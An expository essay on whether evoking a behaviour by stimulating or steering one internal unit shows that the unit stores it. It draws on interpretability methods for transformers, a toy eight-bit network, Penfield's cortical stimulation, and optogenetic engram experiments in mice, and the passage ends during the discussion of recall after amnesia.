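# Whether evoking a behaviour from one internal unit shows that the unit stores it

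## What it means to evoke, carry and store

Localisation, in the study of brains and of artificial neural networks, is the claim that a function or a piece of information belongs to a particular part of the system. Researchers often argue for such a claim from stimulation. They switch on one part, see a behaviour or a recollection appear, and conclude that the part holds what appeared. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield drew this kind of conclusion from patients who reported past scenes when he applied current to the surface of their brains, and it is tempting to draw it about a language model that keeps bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge once engineers turn up one internal quantity. In its plain form the inference runs:

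Switching on unit U produces behaviour B. Therefore U stores B.

A unit is any internal part that someone can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, a group of cells or a layer. Evoking a behaviour means producing it by intervening on a unit instead of giving the input that normally produces it. Storing information means keeping it in lasting structure (the weights of an artificial network, the synapses of a brain) while the unit is silent. The premise describes what happened while U was active, so the stimulation experiment does not by itself establish the conclusion, which is about what is there when U is silent.

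Neuroscientists often draw a weaker conclusion than storage. *What can we learn from inactivation studies*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, describes experiments in which stimulating a region changes behaviour, which researchers take as evidence that the region has a key causal role. In one, stimulating cells in auditory area AL during a categorisation task pushed a monkey's judgements towards the choice that matched the sound frequency to which the stimulated site was tuned. Stimulating area ML did not. AL therefore influences the decision, but whether it also stores the categories remains open.

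The stronger wording is common in research on language models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, annotated 186 claims about the internals of models from 50 papers and judged that roughly half can be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. The study was a pilot, and its count depends on giving verbs such as "encodes" a causal meaning, which Joshi and colleagues grant may be only a habit of the field.

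### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights w and the offset b, while a varies with the input. A layer is a set of neurons, or of larger components, that operate in parallel and pass on their results.

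The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, at each token position, a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the work of layer ℓ in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

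h′ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attn(h₍ℓ₋₁₎), then h₍ℓ₎ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a weight A(t,s) for how much position t draws on position s, and then adds this to the residual stream at t:

Δh(t) = W_O · Σₛ A(t,s) · W_V h(s)

W_V and W_O are trained weight matrices that determine what the head reads and what it writes. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes each position separately: MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each neuron has one row of W₁ as its incoming weights and one column of W₂ as its outgoing weights.

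Two other kinds of unit, directions and features, do not have a component of their own. A direction is a fixed vector φ in the space of activations, and the product φᵀh measures how far the network's current state h lies along it. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. A feature is one of these learned directions, together with a rule for when it counts as active. Single neurons can also be treated as directions, since *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that intervening on a neuron amounts to intervening on a subspace aligned with that neuron's axis.

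### Four interventions

The simplest intervention sets a value. Joshi and colleagues write it in the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation:

do(h := c)

The "do" means that we force h to equal c and let the rest of the computation run as usual, so the probability of an output given do(h := c) reflects the effect of forcing h to that value. If we only observe that h equals c, the probability of the output may reflect an earlier cause of both the output and h's value.

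Steering adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αv

A common choice for v is a difference of means, which is the average of the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour minus their average over examples of the unwanted one.

Activation patching copies a value from one run into another:

h_U(destination run) := h_U(source run)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing, say, the output of one MLP block with the saved values, and records how much the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" change. The experimenter repeats this for every block. Because the prompts differ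 only in the landmark, the result concerns the landmark and not, for instance, the fact that the sentence is in English.

Ablation removes or neutralises a unit to see what is lost:

h_U := 0, or h_U := the average of h_U over a dataset

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

### Carrying and storing

None of these operations changes the weights of an artificial network, so the model is the same after the run as it was before. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as changing behaviour during inference without updating the parameters.

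A network can therefore hold information in two ways. It carries information in its activations, which last only while it runs, and stores information in its weights, which remain when it stops. While a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the identity of the landmark, which came from the prompt. The prompt does not mention Rome, so the link between the Colosseum and Rome has to come from the weights. Shortly before the model answers, its activations carry "Rome" as well. Finding "Rome" in a late activation shows where the model carries the answer at that moment, but the weights that supplied it may be several layers earlier.

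Some published work uses "store" for what a model only carries. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the model "stores" the language of the prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the same verb for a match that patching locates in a run. In both cases the information disappears with the run, so the model carries it. The wording is harmless as long as readers know what it refers to, but a reader who took it literally would search the weights for something that was never there.

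In a brain, the corresponding distinction is between the firing of cells and the synapses that connect them. This distinction is less sharp because firing can alter synapses, so stimulating cells with an electrode may change the stored information it is meant to reveal.

### Four explanations of a successful evocation

Suppose that intervening on unit U evokes behaviour B. One explanation is that U stores B, meaning that U's own lasting structure holds the information that specifies B, and activity in U reads it out.

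U may instead be a trigger, a unit that sets off content stored elsewhere. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes the triggering cause, an event that comes before an effect and is regularly followed by it, from the structuring cause, which is responsible for the trigger having that effect and not another. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. The mouse does not store the cursor's shape. If Dretske's scheme applies, stored information belongs among the structuring causes, but a stimulation experiment varies only a triggering cause.

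A relay passes on content that other parts have computed or stored. Patching finds relays easily because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, an activation copied from layer N of the source run already reflects everything that earlier layers did in that run. The extreme case is the residual stream after the last layer, at the final position. Copying that vector makes the model's next token follow the source run completely, because the output depends on nothing else, but this does not show that the last layer stores everything the model knows. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Patching the neuron's output restores the answer even without the head's contribution. Patching a later component that only passed on the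 neuron's output would restore it just as well.

The remaining explanation is that the effect is an artefact, produced by a route the system does not normally use. According to Barez and colleagues, a steering vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that matches no clean mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a patched value may be incompatible with its new context. Animal experiments have a similar problem. *Spatiotemporally precise optogenetic activation of sensory neurons in freely walking Drosophila* describes using light to switch on chosen neurons in fruit flies, and cautions that such brief impulses do not generally recreate the patterns of activity found in natural behaviour.

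When a steering experiment shows that changing α changes the output, it establishes what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". Claiming that the model represents the concept means claiming that v corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation, which requires further assumptions or evidence. All four explanations predict a working handle, so finding one does not distinguish between them.

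### An eight-bit example

The following network is a constructed example, small enough to describe completely. Unit h is either on (1) or off (0). Eight outgoing weights, each 0 or 1, connect it to eight lamps, and lamp i lights when wᵢh = 1. The weights are, in order, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. A second unit, g, feeds h through a single connection, and h comes on whenever g is on. In normal operation, an outside cue switches on g, which switches on h, and the lamps show 10110010.

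Now an experimenter switches h on directly, without knowing the wiring, and the lamps show 10110010. By the inference above, h stores the pattern. But switching on g produces the same pattern, so by the same inference g stores it too.

| Operation | On g | On h | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulate, without the cue | 10110010 | 10110010 | Activity in either unit is enough to bring out the pattern |
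| Silence, while giving the cue | 00000000 | 00000000 | The cue acts through both units |
| Rewrite the outgoing weights, then stimulate | 10110010 or nothing | Whatever the new weights spell | The content of the pattern depends on the weights leaving h |

The units differ only in the last row. If the experimenter changes the eight weights to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and then switches h on exactly as before, the same stimulation evokes a different pattern, 01100101, on the lamps. If the experimenter cuts the connection from g to h, g evokes nothing, but no value of that one weight will make g evoke a different pattern.

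Rewriting a part can also change the output when the pattern is stored elsewhere. Suppose we insert a row of eight relay units between h's weights and the lamps, each passing its value on unchanged. Crossing the first two wires after the relays changes the output to 01110010, even though the eight weights that encode the pattern stay the same. This shows that the output depends on the wiring, but it does not by itself show that the wiring held the information that distinguished this pattern from the others.

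The entropy of a variable, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how much information it can convey. An on/off value can convey at most one bit, but picking out one of the example's 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns takes eight. Imagine 256 copies of the network, one for each setting of the weights. Switching h on is the same intervention in every copy, but each copy produces a different pattern of lamps, so the intervention makes a pattern appear without determining which one. The other source of information in this network is the set of weights, which can hold exactly eight bits. In general, an evoked output can contain far more information than the intervention supplied, and the rest must come from elsewhere in the system or its input.

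How far this argument applies depends on how much information the intervention supplied. Setting one neuron to a 16-bit number supplies at most 16 bits, so most of the content of a long, detailed output must come from another source. But a residual-stream vector of 4,096 such numbers can hold 65,536 bits, so patching in a whole vector may supply the content along with the stimulation. Steering requires similar caution, because it supplies the vector v as well as the single number α. Even where the argument fully applies, it shows only that the content was not in the value that was set, and leaves open where the content was.

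In the example, whether h stores the pattern depends on what we count as part of the unit. If h is only the on/off value, it triggers a pattern that lies outside it, but if h also includes its eight outgoing weights, it stores the pattern. No experiment can settle which definition to use, because the network is the same under both. We could also count each weight as part of the lamp it feeds into, in which case the pattern is spread over eight units that hold one bit each. The same question arises for synapses, since each one joins two cells.

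Researchers often don't state where they draw a unit's boundary in a transformer. A claim that an MLP neuron stores a fact makes sense if the neuron includes its column of W₂, which determines what it writes into the residual stream. An attention head, as usually defined, includes its weight matrices. A direction in the residual stream can carry information but has no weights of its own, so a claim that it stores something must be a claim about the weights that write along it or read from it.

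### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers in both fields describe these experiments in terms of sufficiency and necessity. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* gives the usual interpretation in neuroscience, that activating a circuit reveals whether it is sufficient for a behaviour and inhibiting it reveals whether it is necessary. It adds that redundant circuits complicate both results. For artificial networks, Heimersheim and Nanda base the two tests on patching activations between a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain it.

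Restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. If a component C responds only when both A and B have their clean values, restoring A alone has no effect and corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If C responds when either has its clean value, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no damage because B is still in place. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the second pattern for an idealised model in which many carriers hold the same information. Patching any one of them flips the decision, provided each carries enough of the difference, but removing one may change nothing. Different quantities determine the two effects, and neither limits the other without further assumptions.

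Trained networks show a partial form of this redundancy. When researchers ablate certain attention heads that a model uses to name the right person in a sentence, backup heads that had contributed little make up for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads restored about 0.7 of that effect, so ablation alone would show only about 0.3 of what the ablated component contributes.

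A unit can store information without being necessary. Suppose the eight-bit network has a second unit with the same eight weights as h, g drives both, and a lamp lights if either unit turns it on. Silencing h now changes nothing, although its weights still specify the full pattern. A unit can also be both sufficient and necessary without storing any of what it evokes, as g is in the original network. Switching g on is enough to produce the pattern, and silencing it abolishes the response to the cue, yet its one connection holds none of the eight bits.

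Sufficiency has a weaker and a stricter sense. In the weaker sense, the experimenter switches a unit on and leaves everything else working. For the stricter sense, Barez and colleagues define a score. They replace the activations of all components outside the chosen set S with reference values, then divide the remaining performance by the original performance. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model begins a protein, applies a similar test by setting every component to zero except a hypothesised circuit and checking whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour. In the constructed network, g is sufficient only in the weaker sense, because switching it on produces nothing when h is held off. Most demonstrations of evocation use the weaker sense, so the rest of the system can supply whatever the unit lacks.

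Even h, which passes when g is held off, is sufficient only given its weights, the lamps and the power that lights them. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called a cause of this sort an "inus" condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of a larger condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Activity in h is insufficient alone, but it completes a set of conditions that is sufficient, and that set is unnecessary because somebody could light the lamps by hand. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, argues that Mackie's account gives the best treatment of preemption, in which one cause acts and another would have produced the same effect had the first not acted, though he thinks the account needs drastic revision on other grounds. Backup heads are roughly a case of preemption. Necessity also depends on the rest of the system, since h is necessary for the response to the cue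 only as long as no twin is present and no other path leads from the cue to the lamps.

In an artificial network, the experimenter can at least hold these surroundings fixed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes such a network as a complete causal graph that fully accounts for how any input becomes an output, and researchers can run the same input twice with a single value changed. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* warns that any manipulation of a brain, by contrast, moves it into a new state, perhaps with a different level of attention or perceptual threshold, so a behaviour may appear or vanish for reasons that have little to do with the targeted cells. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* raises the same difficulty for cells that were active during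 learning and later evoke the learned response when stimulated with light, because the effects spread through the network in ways that measuring those cells alone cannot reveal.

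## Electrical stimulation of the human brain and evoked memories

Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake so they could tell him what they felt. Before removing the tissue he thought caused the seizures, he touched one point after another on the exposed brain with an electrode to learn which areas he had to spare. Earlier work on localisation had led him to expect many of the effects. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* reports that current on the motor strip moved the opposite side of the body, to the patients' surprise, and that current on the primary visual area produced flashes, colours and abstract patterns. In the regions around the primary visual and auditory areas, however, patients had full hallucinations that meant something to them.

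Some patients believed that what they saw or heard came from their own past. One recalled a circus travelling at night. Penfield and Perot (1963) call such reports "experiential responses" and describe the cases one by one in their final summary, *The Brain's Record of Auditory and Visual Experience*. The patients found the experiences more vivid than ordinary remembering and never had two at once. They knew throughout that they were in an operating room.

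Such responses were rare. In a critical 1980 paper, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Geoffrey Loftus cited Penfield's count of 40 patients out of 1,132, or 3.5%. *The Myth About Wilder Penfield's Brain Zapping* (2025), a polemical blog post, reproduces the passage. *Explaining How Brain Stimulation Can Evoke Memories* (Jacobs, Lega and Anderson, 2012) gives 8%, citing Penfield and Perot. Forty is 8% of about 500, so the two figures probably describe the same people, first as a share of all the patients and then of those whose temporal lobes Penfield stimulated. Within the cortex, current evoked memories mainly from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain.

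In Penfield's 1967 book, *The Excitable Cortex in Conscious Man*, a patient called T.S. said under stimulation that he felt as though he were in the bathroom at school. Another patient, M.M., heard a voice calling and said that "it seemed to be something that happened years ago". Penfield wrote that this was an incident from her childhood, that she could never have recalled it without the electrode, and that she knew at once she must have lived through it. The post *The Myth About Wilder Penfield's Brain Zapping* objects that M.M.'s own words are much more hesitant than his summary of them. It is right about this, whether or not its wider doubts about memory and the brain are justified.

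From cases like these Penfield concluded that the brain keeps a permanent record of experience. The 1963 summary describes "a remarkable record of the stream of each individual's awareness", which the electrode could reactivate. He first placed this record in the temporal cortex, where he had applied the current, but later changed his mind about its location. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) he wrote that stimulating this cortex "activates a record located at a distance from that cortex", most likely in the diencephalon, deep in the upper brain stem. He still believed in the record, but now thought that the stimulated cortex triggered it rather than stored it. He had already leaned toward this view in a 1958 essay, which described a "key mechanism" in the temporal lobe that unlocks the past.

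### Repetition, removal and the spread of current

Applying the same current to the same site did not bring back the same scene in T.S., although it should have if the site stored the scene and the current read it out. When Penfield stimulated near the point that had evoked a scene of the school bathroom, T.S. spoke of a street corner, and when he repeated the stimulation, T.S. recalled a song from a musical. M.M. heard the same woman calling the second time, but now the woman was at a lumber yard. Penfield thought that the choice of experience "seems to depend on chance", and that the experience might be recent or many years old. However, Jacobs and colleagues point out that a few of his case reports describe the same memory returning with repeated stimulation at one site.

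When repeated stimulation gives different results, unlike in the network with eight lamps, something that varies must help determine them. This could be the patient's train of thought, a small shift in the electrode's position, or an after-effect of the previous pulse. A site that held several scenes might also produce different results. The variation is therefore evidence against a simple scheme of one site per memory, but it does not rule out other forms of storage.

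Penfield went on to remove some of the tissue he had stimulated. When he removed an area where current had seemed to evoke a specific memory, the patient could still recall that memory. This is what one would expect if the cortex was a trigger or a relay. It does not quite rule out storage in the removed tissue, because the brain might keep a second copy, for instance on the other side, but anyone who claims the memory was stored there needs evidence of that copy.

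It is also hard to say which tissue an electrode stimulates. In an idealised uniform conductor, a current I leaving a small contact has, at distance r, the density

J = I / (4πr²)

Doubling the current extends the reach of any given current density by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Researchers can confine the current by passing it between two neighbouring contacts, but a cell that fires still sends impulses down its axon to places the current never reached. Strong stimulation can also leave afterdischarges, bursts of seizure-like activity that outlast the current. Jacobs and colleagues list Penfield and Perot's study among those in which afterdischarges accompanied evoked memories. Penfield and Perot also collect cases in which a seizure brought on such an experience without an electrode, so in some patients the current may only have started a small seizure, which then spread along its usual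 path.

In 1982 the neurologist Pierre Gloor and his colleagues argued that experiential phenomena depend on the limbic system, a group of structures on the inner side of the temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. On this view, stimulating the outer surface of the lobe evokes a memory only if the activity spreads to the limbic structures. *Experiential phenomenon on cortical stimulation*, a letter to a neurology journal, describes evidence for and against this view. Halgren and colleagues had used electrodes deep in the brain to identify medial temporal structures as a source of these experiences, while Moriarity and colleagues reported that stimulating the outer temporal cortex could evoke "memories" even after surgeons had removed the medial temporal lobe on the same side. That finding is evidence against any need for the limbic structures next to the electrode, but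 it is weaker evidence against Gloor's general claim, because activity could still have reached the limbic structures on the other side.

In 1990, Gloor proposed how stimulating one place in the brain might evoke a whole memory. He suggested that stimulation creates a fragment of a pattern there, and that activity elsewhere fills in the rest until the brain as a whole approximates the state that belongs to a distant memory. If so, most of the memory's content comes from outside the stimulated place.

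### Whether the evoked scenes were memories

In 1967, the psychologist Ulric Neisser questioned the assumption that the patients were remembering something. He compared their reports to dreams, which people construct rather than replay. Loftus and Loftus reviewed Penfield's protocols and had the impression that even the lifelike reports were reconstructions or inferences. They suggested that the so-called memories consisted of thoughts and ideas the patient had just before and during the stimulation.

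*Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (2022), a review for neurosurgeons, develops this into a hypothesis about how the mistake arises. On this account, the current produces some mental event, perhaps a fragment of an image with a sense of familiarity. The patient then has to decide where it came from, and naturally calls it a memory because the surgeon is asking what the patient remembers. The review lists four observations that the hypothesis would explain: the reports are fragmentary, stimulation causes retrieval errors in controlled studies, surgeons have rarely reproduced Penfield's results, and techniques that evoke such experiences have been of little use in treating memory disorders.

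Ordinary memories are fragmentary too, so the fragmentary nature of the evoked experiences counts more against Penfield's claim of a continuous record than against the claim that his patients were remembering. The errors of retrieval are better evidence, since they show directly that current can lead a person to misjudge what happened. Curot, Roux and colleagues (2020), in *Awake Craniotomy and Memory Induction Through Electrical Stimulation*, address the failure to reproduce Penfield's results. They confirm that no surgical team since Penfield had published on memories evoked during awake operations, which they call highly surprising, but they attribute this mainly to changes in practice. Surgeons now use different anaesthetics and current settings, have less time, and question patients less fully afterwards. If this explanation is right, the lack of published cases since the 1960s is weak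 evidence about whether Penfield's patients were remembering.

Later reports have come from a different setting, hospital wards where patients spend days or weeks with electrodes in place. Curot, Busigny and colleagues (2017), in *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation*, gathered 80 years of published cases, added their own, and classified them by type of memory. The cases covered every kind of memory that people can put into words. Most of the memories had little detail, and only a few were episodic, that is, memories of a particular event. Between 0.3% and 0.59% of stimulations produced any reminiscence, and only one patient reported a clearly detailed episode that he said he had not thought about since it happened. Curot and colleagues conclude that the results do not support Penfield's idea of a stable record that electrical current can replay.

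At a rate of only three to six per thousand stimulations, the reminiscences could be coincidental. A person lying awake for hours with little to do will remember things anyway, and some of these memories will coincide with a pulse. Ruling out coincidence requires either sham pulses, which the patient believes are real but which deliver no current, or an effect that recurs at one site and not at others.

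If the patients put the scenes together on the spot, the inference to storage fails at an earlier step than Penfield supposed. M.M.'s report of a woman's voice and a lumber yard must have drawn on stored information, but no stored scene would match it, so there would be no scene to locate in the brain. Checking a report against an outside source, such as a relative who was there, could show whether the patient had recalled the scene or constructed it. The patient's sense of familiarity cannot show this, since the current may have produced that too.

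### A site that evoked memories of high school

In one respect, the later cases count against both Penfield's critics and his own view that chance determines which memory appears. Curot and colleagues found that the kind of memory depended largely on the site stimulated. Stimulating the rhinal cortex, a region beside the hippocampus, mostly evoked facts about the patient's own life, and only stimulating the hippocampus evoked memories of particular events. Of the stimulations that evoked any memory, 94.1% were in the temporal lobe. Researchers had also stimulated the frontal and parietal lobes, which take part in memory as well, so a region can be involved in memory even if stimulating it does not evoke one.

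Jacobs and colleagues studied one such site in a man in his thirties who had strips of electrodes on the surface of his brain for four weeks so that surgeons could find the origin of his seizures. When the researchers passed 8 milliamperes between Electrode 17, on the underside of the left temporal lobe, and the contact on its outer side, he began to remember things from high school and asked, "Why is this suddenly popping in my head?" A few minutes later, 5 milliamperes had the same effect. Fourteen days later, the researchers paired Electrode 17 with the contact on its inner side, and he remembered high school twice more, at 6 and 4 milliamperes. Stimulation elsewhere evoked no memories, and these recollections occurred without afterdischarges. His seizures had never evoked memories of high school.

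*The Brain's High School Spot* (Neuroskeptic, 2011), a commentary on the study, notes that repeated stimulation brought up different memories from the same period. Chance is a poor explanation for the constant topic. If a fifth of this man's idle recollections concerned high school, the probability that three later, independent recollections would match the topic of the first is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The later recollections were not fully independent, because by then he knew what had happened before, but the first took him by surprise.

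After these sessions the researchers recorded from the same electrodes without stimulating. They wrote 32 questions, eight each about people from the patient's high school, other things about the school, people from elsewhere, and geographical places. The patient read each question, pictured the answer with his eyes closed, and then said it aloud. He went through the set ten times, for a total of 320 trials in 134 minutes. The researchers measured the strength of the signal at every electrode in six frequency bands. They focused mainly on the band from 65 to 150 hertz, called high gamma, which rises and falls with the firing rate of nearby neurons.

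Only at Electrode 17 did activity differ between the high-school questions and the rest. High-gamma activity there rose after every question, but from about 350 to 450 milliseconds after the question appeared, it rose less for high school (p < 10⁻⁶). The patient had rated the high-school answers as slightly harder to picture, so the researchers tested whether difficulty or response time could account for the difference, and neither did. Autobiographical content was another possible confound, because all the high-school questions concerned his own life, many of the others did not, and the site responded less to autobiographical questions in general. When the researchers compared only autobiographical questions, the effect of high school was weaker but remained (p < 0.02).

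This is much stronger evidence than evocation alone, because any electrode could have stood out in the recordings, and the one that did had evoked the memories. The site therefore takes part in ordinary recall of the same topic, which makes it less likely that the effect was an artefact. Jacobs and colleagues predict more generally that stimulating a site can evoke a memory if recordings from that site look distinctive when the person retrieves the memory unaided. They read the result as support for Gloor's view that the current imitates a fragment of the normal pattern and the rest of the brain completes it.

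However, the site was less active when the patient recalled high school, whereas a store of high-school memories would be expected to be more active. Jacobs and colleagues reply that this type of stimulation generally inhibits the tissue under the electrode, so both the current and ordinary recall would have lowered activity there. They suggest that some cells at the site fall silent during recall of high school while others respond to many memories, and say that testing this would require recordings from individual neurons. If they are right, the experiment was closer to silencing a unit than to activating one. The memory might then have appeared because the site had stopped suppressing it, which would make the site a poor candidate for where the memory was stored. Once the patient began to picture his answers, high-school answers were instead accompanied by more high-gamma activity than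 the others, at certain phases of a slower rhythm.

The recordings were made after both stimulation sessions, so the stimulation itself may have altered synapses and helped link this patch of cortex to high school. Recordings made before the first pulse would have ruled this out, but nobody had a reason to ask about high school until the patient mentioned it. Nobody tested what would happen without the site either, because the doctors could not find a single source for the seizures and took the electrodes out without removing any tissue.

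A recording shows what a site carries while the patient remembers, but not whether the site stores the memory. Electrode 17 would give the same reading if the region only relayed the topic of a memory or helped to select memories kept elsewhere. Jacobs and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say that the site was sufficient to evoke the memories but is not necessarily the only cortical region storing them, and they believe that distributed networks store memories in general. Their electrode was also too coarse to single out particular neurons, because it summed the activity of roughly 500,000 of them and stimulated them together. Experiments on mice can mark the cells that were active during learning and switch on only those.

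## Reactivated memory cells in mice

In 2007 neuroscientists introduced mice in which the cells active during learning carry a lasting mark, and by 2012 they could switch on only the marked cells with light. They call these cells "engram cells", after a word that the German zoologist Richard Semon coined about a century ago. Semon used "engram" to mean a lasting change that an experience leaves in the brain and that can lie dormant until a cue reactivates it. The name therefore presupposes that the cells store something, so "tagged cells" is safer while that is in question.

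### Tagging cells and switching them on

Neurons that become active switch on a gene called c-fos within minutes. The tagging method uses this gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when a cell reads the gene. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) sets out the method step by step. In specially bred mice, the c-fos promoter also makes active cells produce a protein called tTA. Researchers inject a virus that gives cells in one brain region the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, and tTA switches that gene on. Channelrhodopsin-2 is a channel in the cell's membrane that opens under blue light and lets positive ions in, which makes the neuron fire.

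While the mice eat food containing the antibiotic doxycycline, tTA cannot switch on the channelrhodopsin gene, so a cell acquires the channel only if it is active when the drug is absent. The researchers take the mice off the drug, train them and then put them back on it, so that later experiences tag no more cells. An optical fibre above the region delivers the light.

Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT applied the method to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus in which only 2 to 6% of the cells are active in any one place. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues first put mice in a chamber, context A, with the light sometimes on and sometimes off. The mice were still on doxycycline and had no tagged cells, and they froze less than 5% of the time. Frightened mice freeze, or stay motionless, so freezing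 is a standard measure of fear. After two days off the drug, the mice went into a second chamber, context B, with a different shape, smell and lighting, where they heard tones that ended in a foot shock. Back on doxycycline, they returned to context A for five daily sessions, in which three minutes without light alternated with three minutes of light pulses at 20 hertz. They froze when the light came on, although they had never been shocked in that chamber.

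| Mice (number) | Where the tagged cells had been active | Freezing in context A with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Main group (12) | Context B, with shock | About 15% |
| Off doxycycline for one day instead of two (5) | Context B, with shock | About 25% |
| Light on both sides of the brain (6) | Context B, with shock | About 35% |
| No shock (12) | Context B, without shock | No increase |
| Fluorescent label without channelrhodopsin (12) | Context B, with shock | No increase |
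| Tagged in a harmless context C, then shocked in B (5) | Context C | No significant increase |

Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time in the place where they received the shocks. Part of the gap came from cells tagged in the home cage while the mice were off the drug, since shortening that period tagged fewer of them and raised the freezing. *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus*, a later study with a similar design, also found that light raised freezing only in mice whose tagged cells had channelrhodopsin.

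*Light activates ingrained fear memories*, a news report, quotes Xu Liu as saying that memories "really do reside in very specific brain cells". *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, a later review, still describes such experiments as direct evidence that discrete populations of neurons encode specific memories.

The controls rule out the possibility that light alone, or activity in any group of dentate cells, makes a mouse freeze. But the unshocked mice had as many tagged cells as the main group, and the same light had no effect on them, so the freezing depended on something that the shock had changed, either in these cells or elsewhere. Liu and colleagues favour a change elsewhere. On their account, the dentate cells hold the context, and the fear memory forms when information about the context and the shock reaches the basolateral amygdala together. If that is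 right, the tagged cells may store the context, but they trigger the fear rather than store it.

Whether a mouse freezes in a given period also provides at most one bit of information, whereas Penfield's patients could describe what they saw. The freezing doesn't show whether context B came to the mouse's mind.

### A false memory

In *Implanting false memories*, the annotated version of a 2013 paper, Ramirez describes the next experiment, which used a response that did not depend on the light being on. His team tagged the dentate cells that were active while mice explored chamber A, where nothing happened to them. The next day, the team shocked the mice in chamber B while using light to reactivate those cells. The mice later froze in A without any light, but not in a third chamber, C. When the team tagged the cells active in C instead, the mice came to fear C and not A.

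Mice that received shocks without light, or whose labelled cells lacked channelrhodopsin, did not become afraid of context A. The false memory also competed with the true one, since mice with reactivated cells froze less in context B than the controls did. In a different test, mice avoided one chamber of a two-chamber apparatus after the researchers had shocked them elsewhere while reactivating the cells labelled in that chamber.

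The result depends on how well the tagged cells distinguish one chamber from another. If two chambers activate dentate cells independently, the expected share of cells active in both is

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C)

With 6% of cells active in each chamber, 0.36% of all cells would be active in both by chance, and the measured overlap in the dentate gyrus did not differ from that. In CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, about 30% of the tagged cells responded to both chambers, and applying the same procedure to CA1 created no false memory.

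In the 2012 experiment, the light may only have set off a reaction that the cells had come to drive. When the light was paired with shock, however, the mouse learned fear while the light was on and later showed it in the real context A. Activity in the tagged cells must therefore have represented A in a form that the rest of the brain could use for learning. This means the cells carry the identity of the chamber, but they need not store it, because a relay could pass the same test. If some cells in the nose responded only to the smell of A, activating them with light during shocks would probably also make the mouse afraid of A, but nobody would conclude that those cells store a memory of the chamber.

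### Recall after the loss of a memory

In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues in the same laboratory tested what happens to tagged cells when a mouse loses the memory. New memories become stable over the hours after learning, and drugs that block protein synthesis during this time cause amnesia. The leading explanation was that synapses need new proteins to stay strong. Ryan's team trained mice in context B and immediately afterwards injected them with either a salt solution or anisomycin, one of these drugs.

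A day later they compared tagged and untagged dentate cells in brain slices. They stimulated the fibres that reach these cells from the entorhinal cortex, the main input to the hippocampus, and measured the currents through two kinds of receptor. The ratio

R = I(AMPA) / I(NMDA)

rises when a synapse has become stronger. In the mice that had received the salt solution, R was higher in tagged cells than in their untagged neighbours, and the tagged cells also had more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which most such synapses sit. After anisomycin, tagged and untagged cells no longer differed in either respect.

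Without light, the behaviour of the mice matched these measurements. The day after training, the anisomycin group froze much less in context B than the control group. The next day, in context A, light on the tagged cells made both groups freeze the same amount. A day later, the anisomycin group was still amnesic in context B. Light also evoked recall eight days after training and when the researchers used a different drug, and it made the amnesic mice avoid a zone where it came on.

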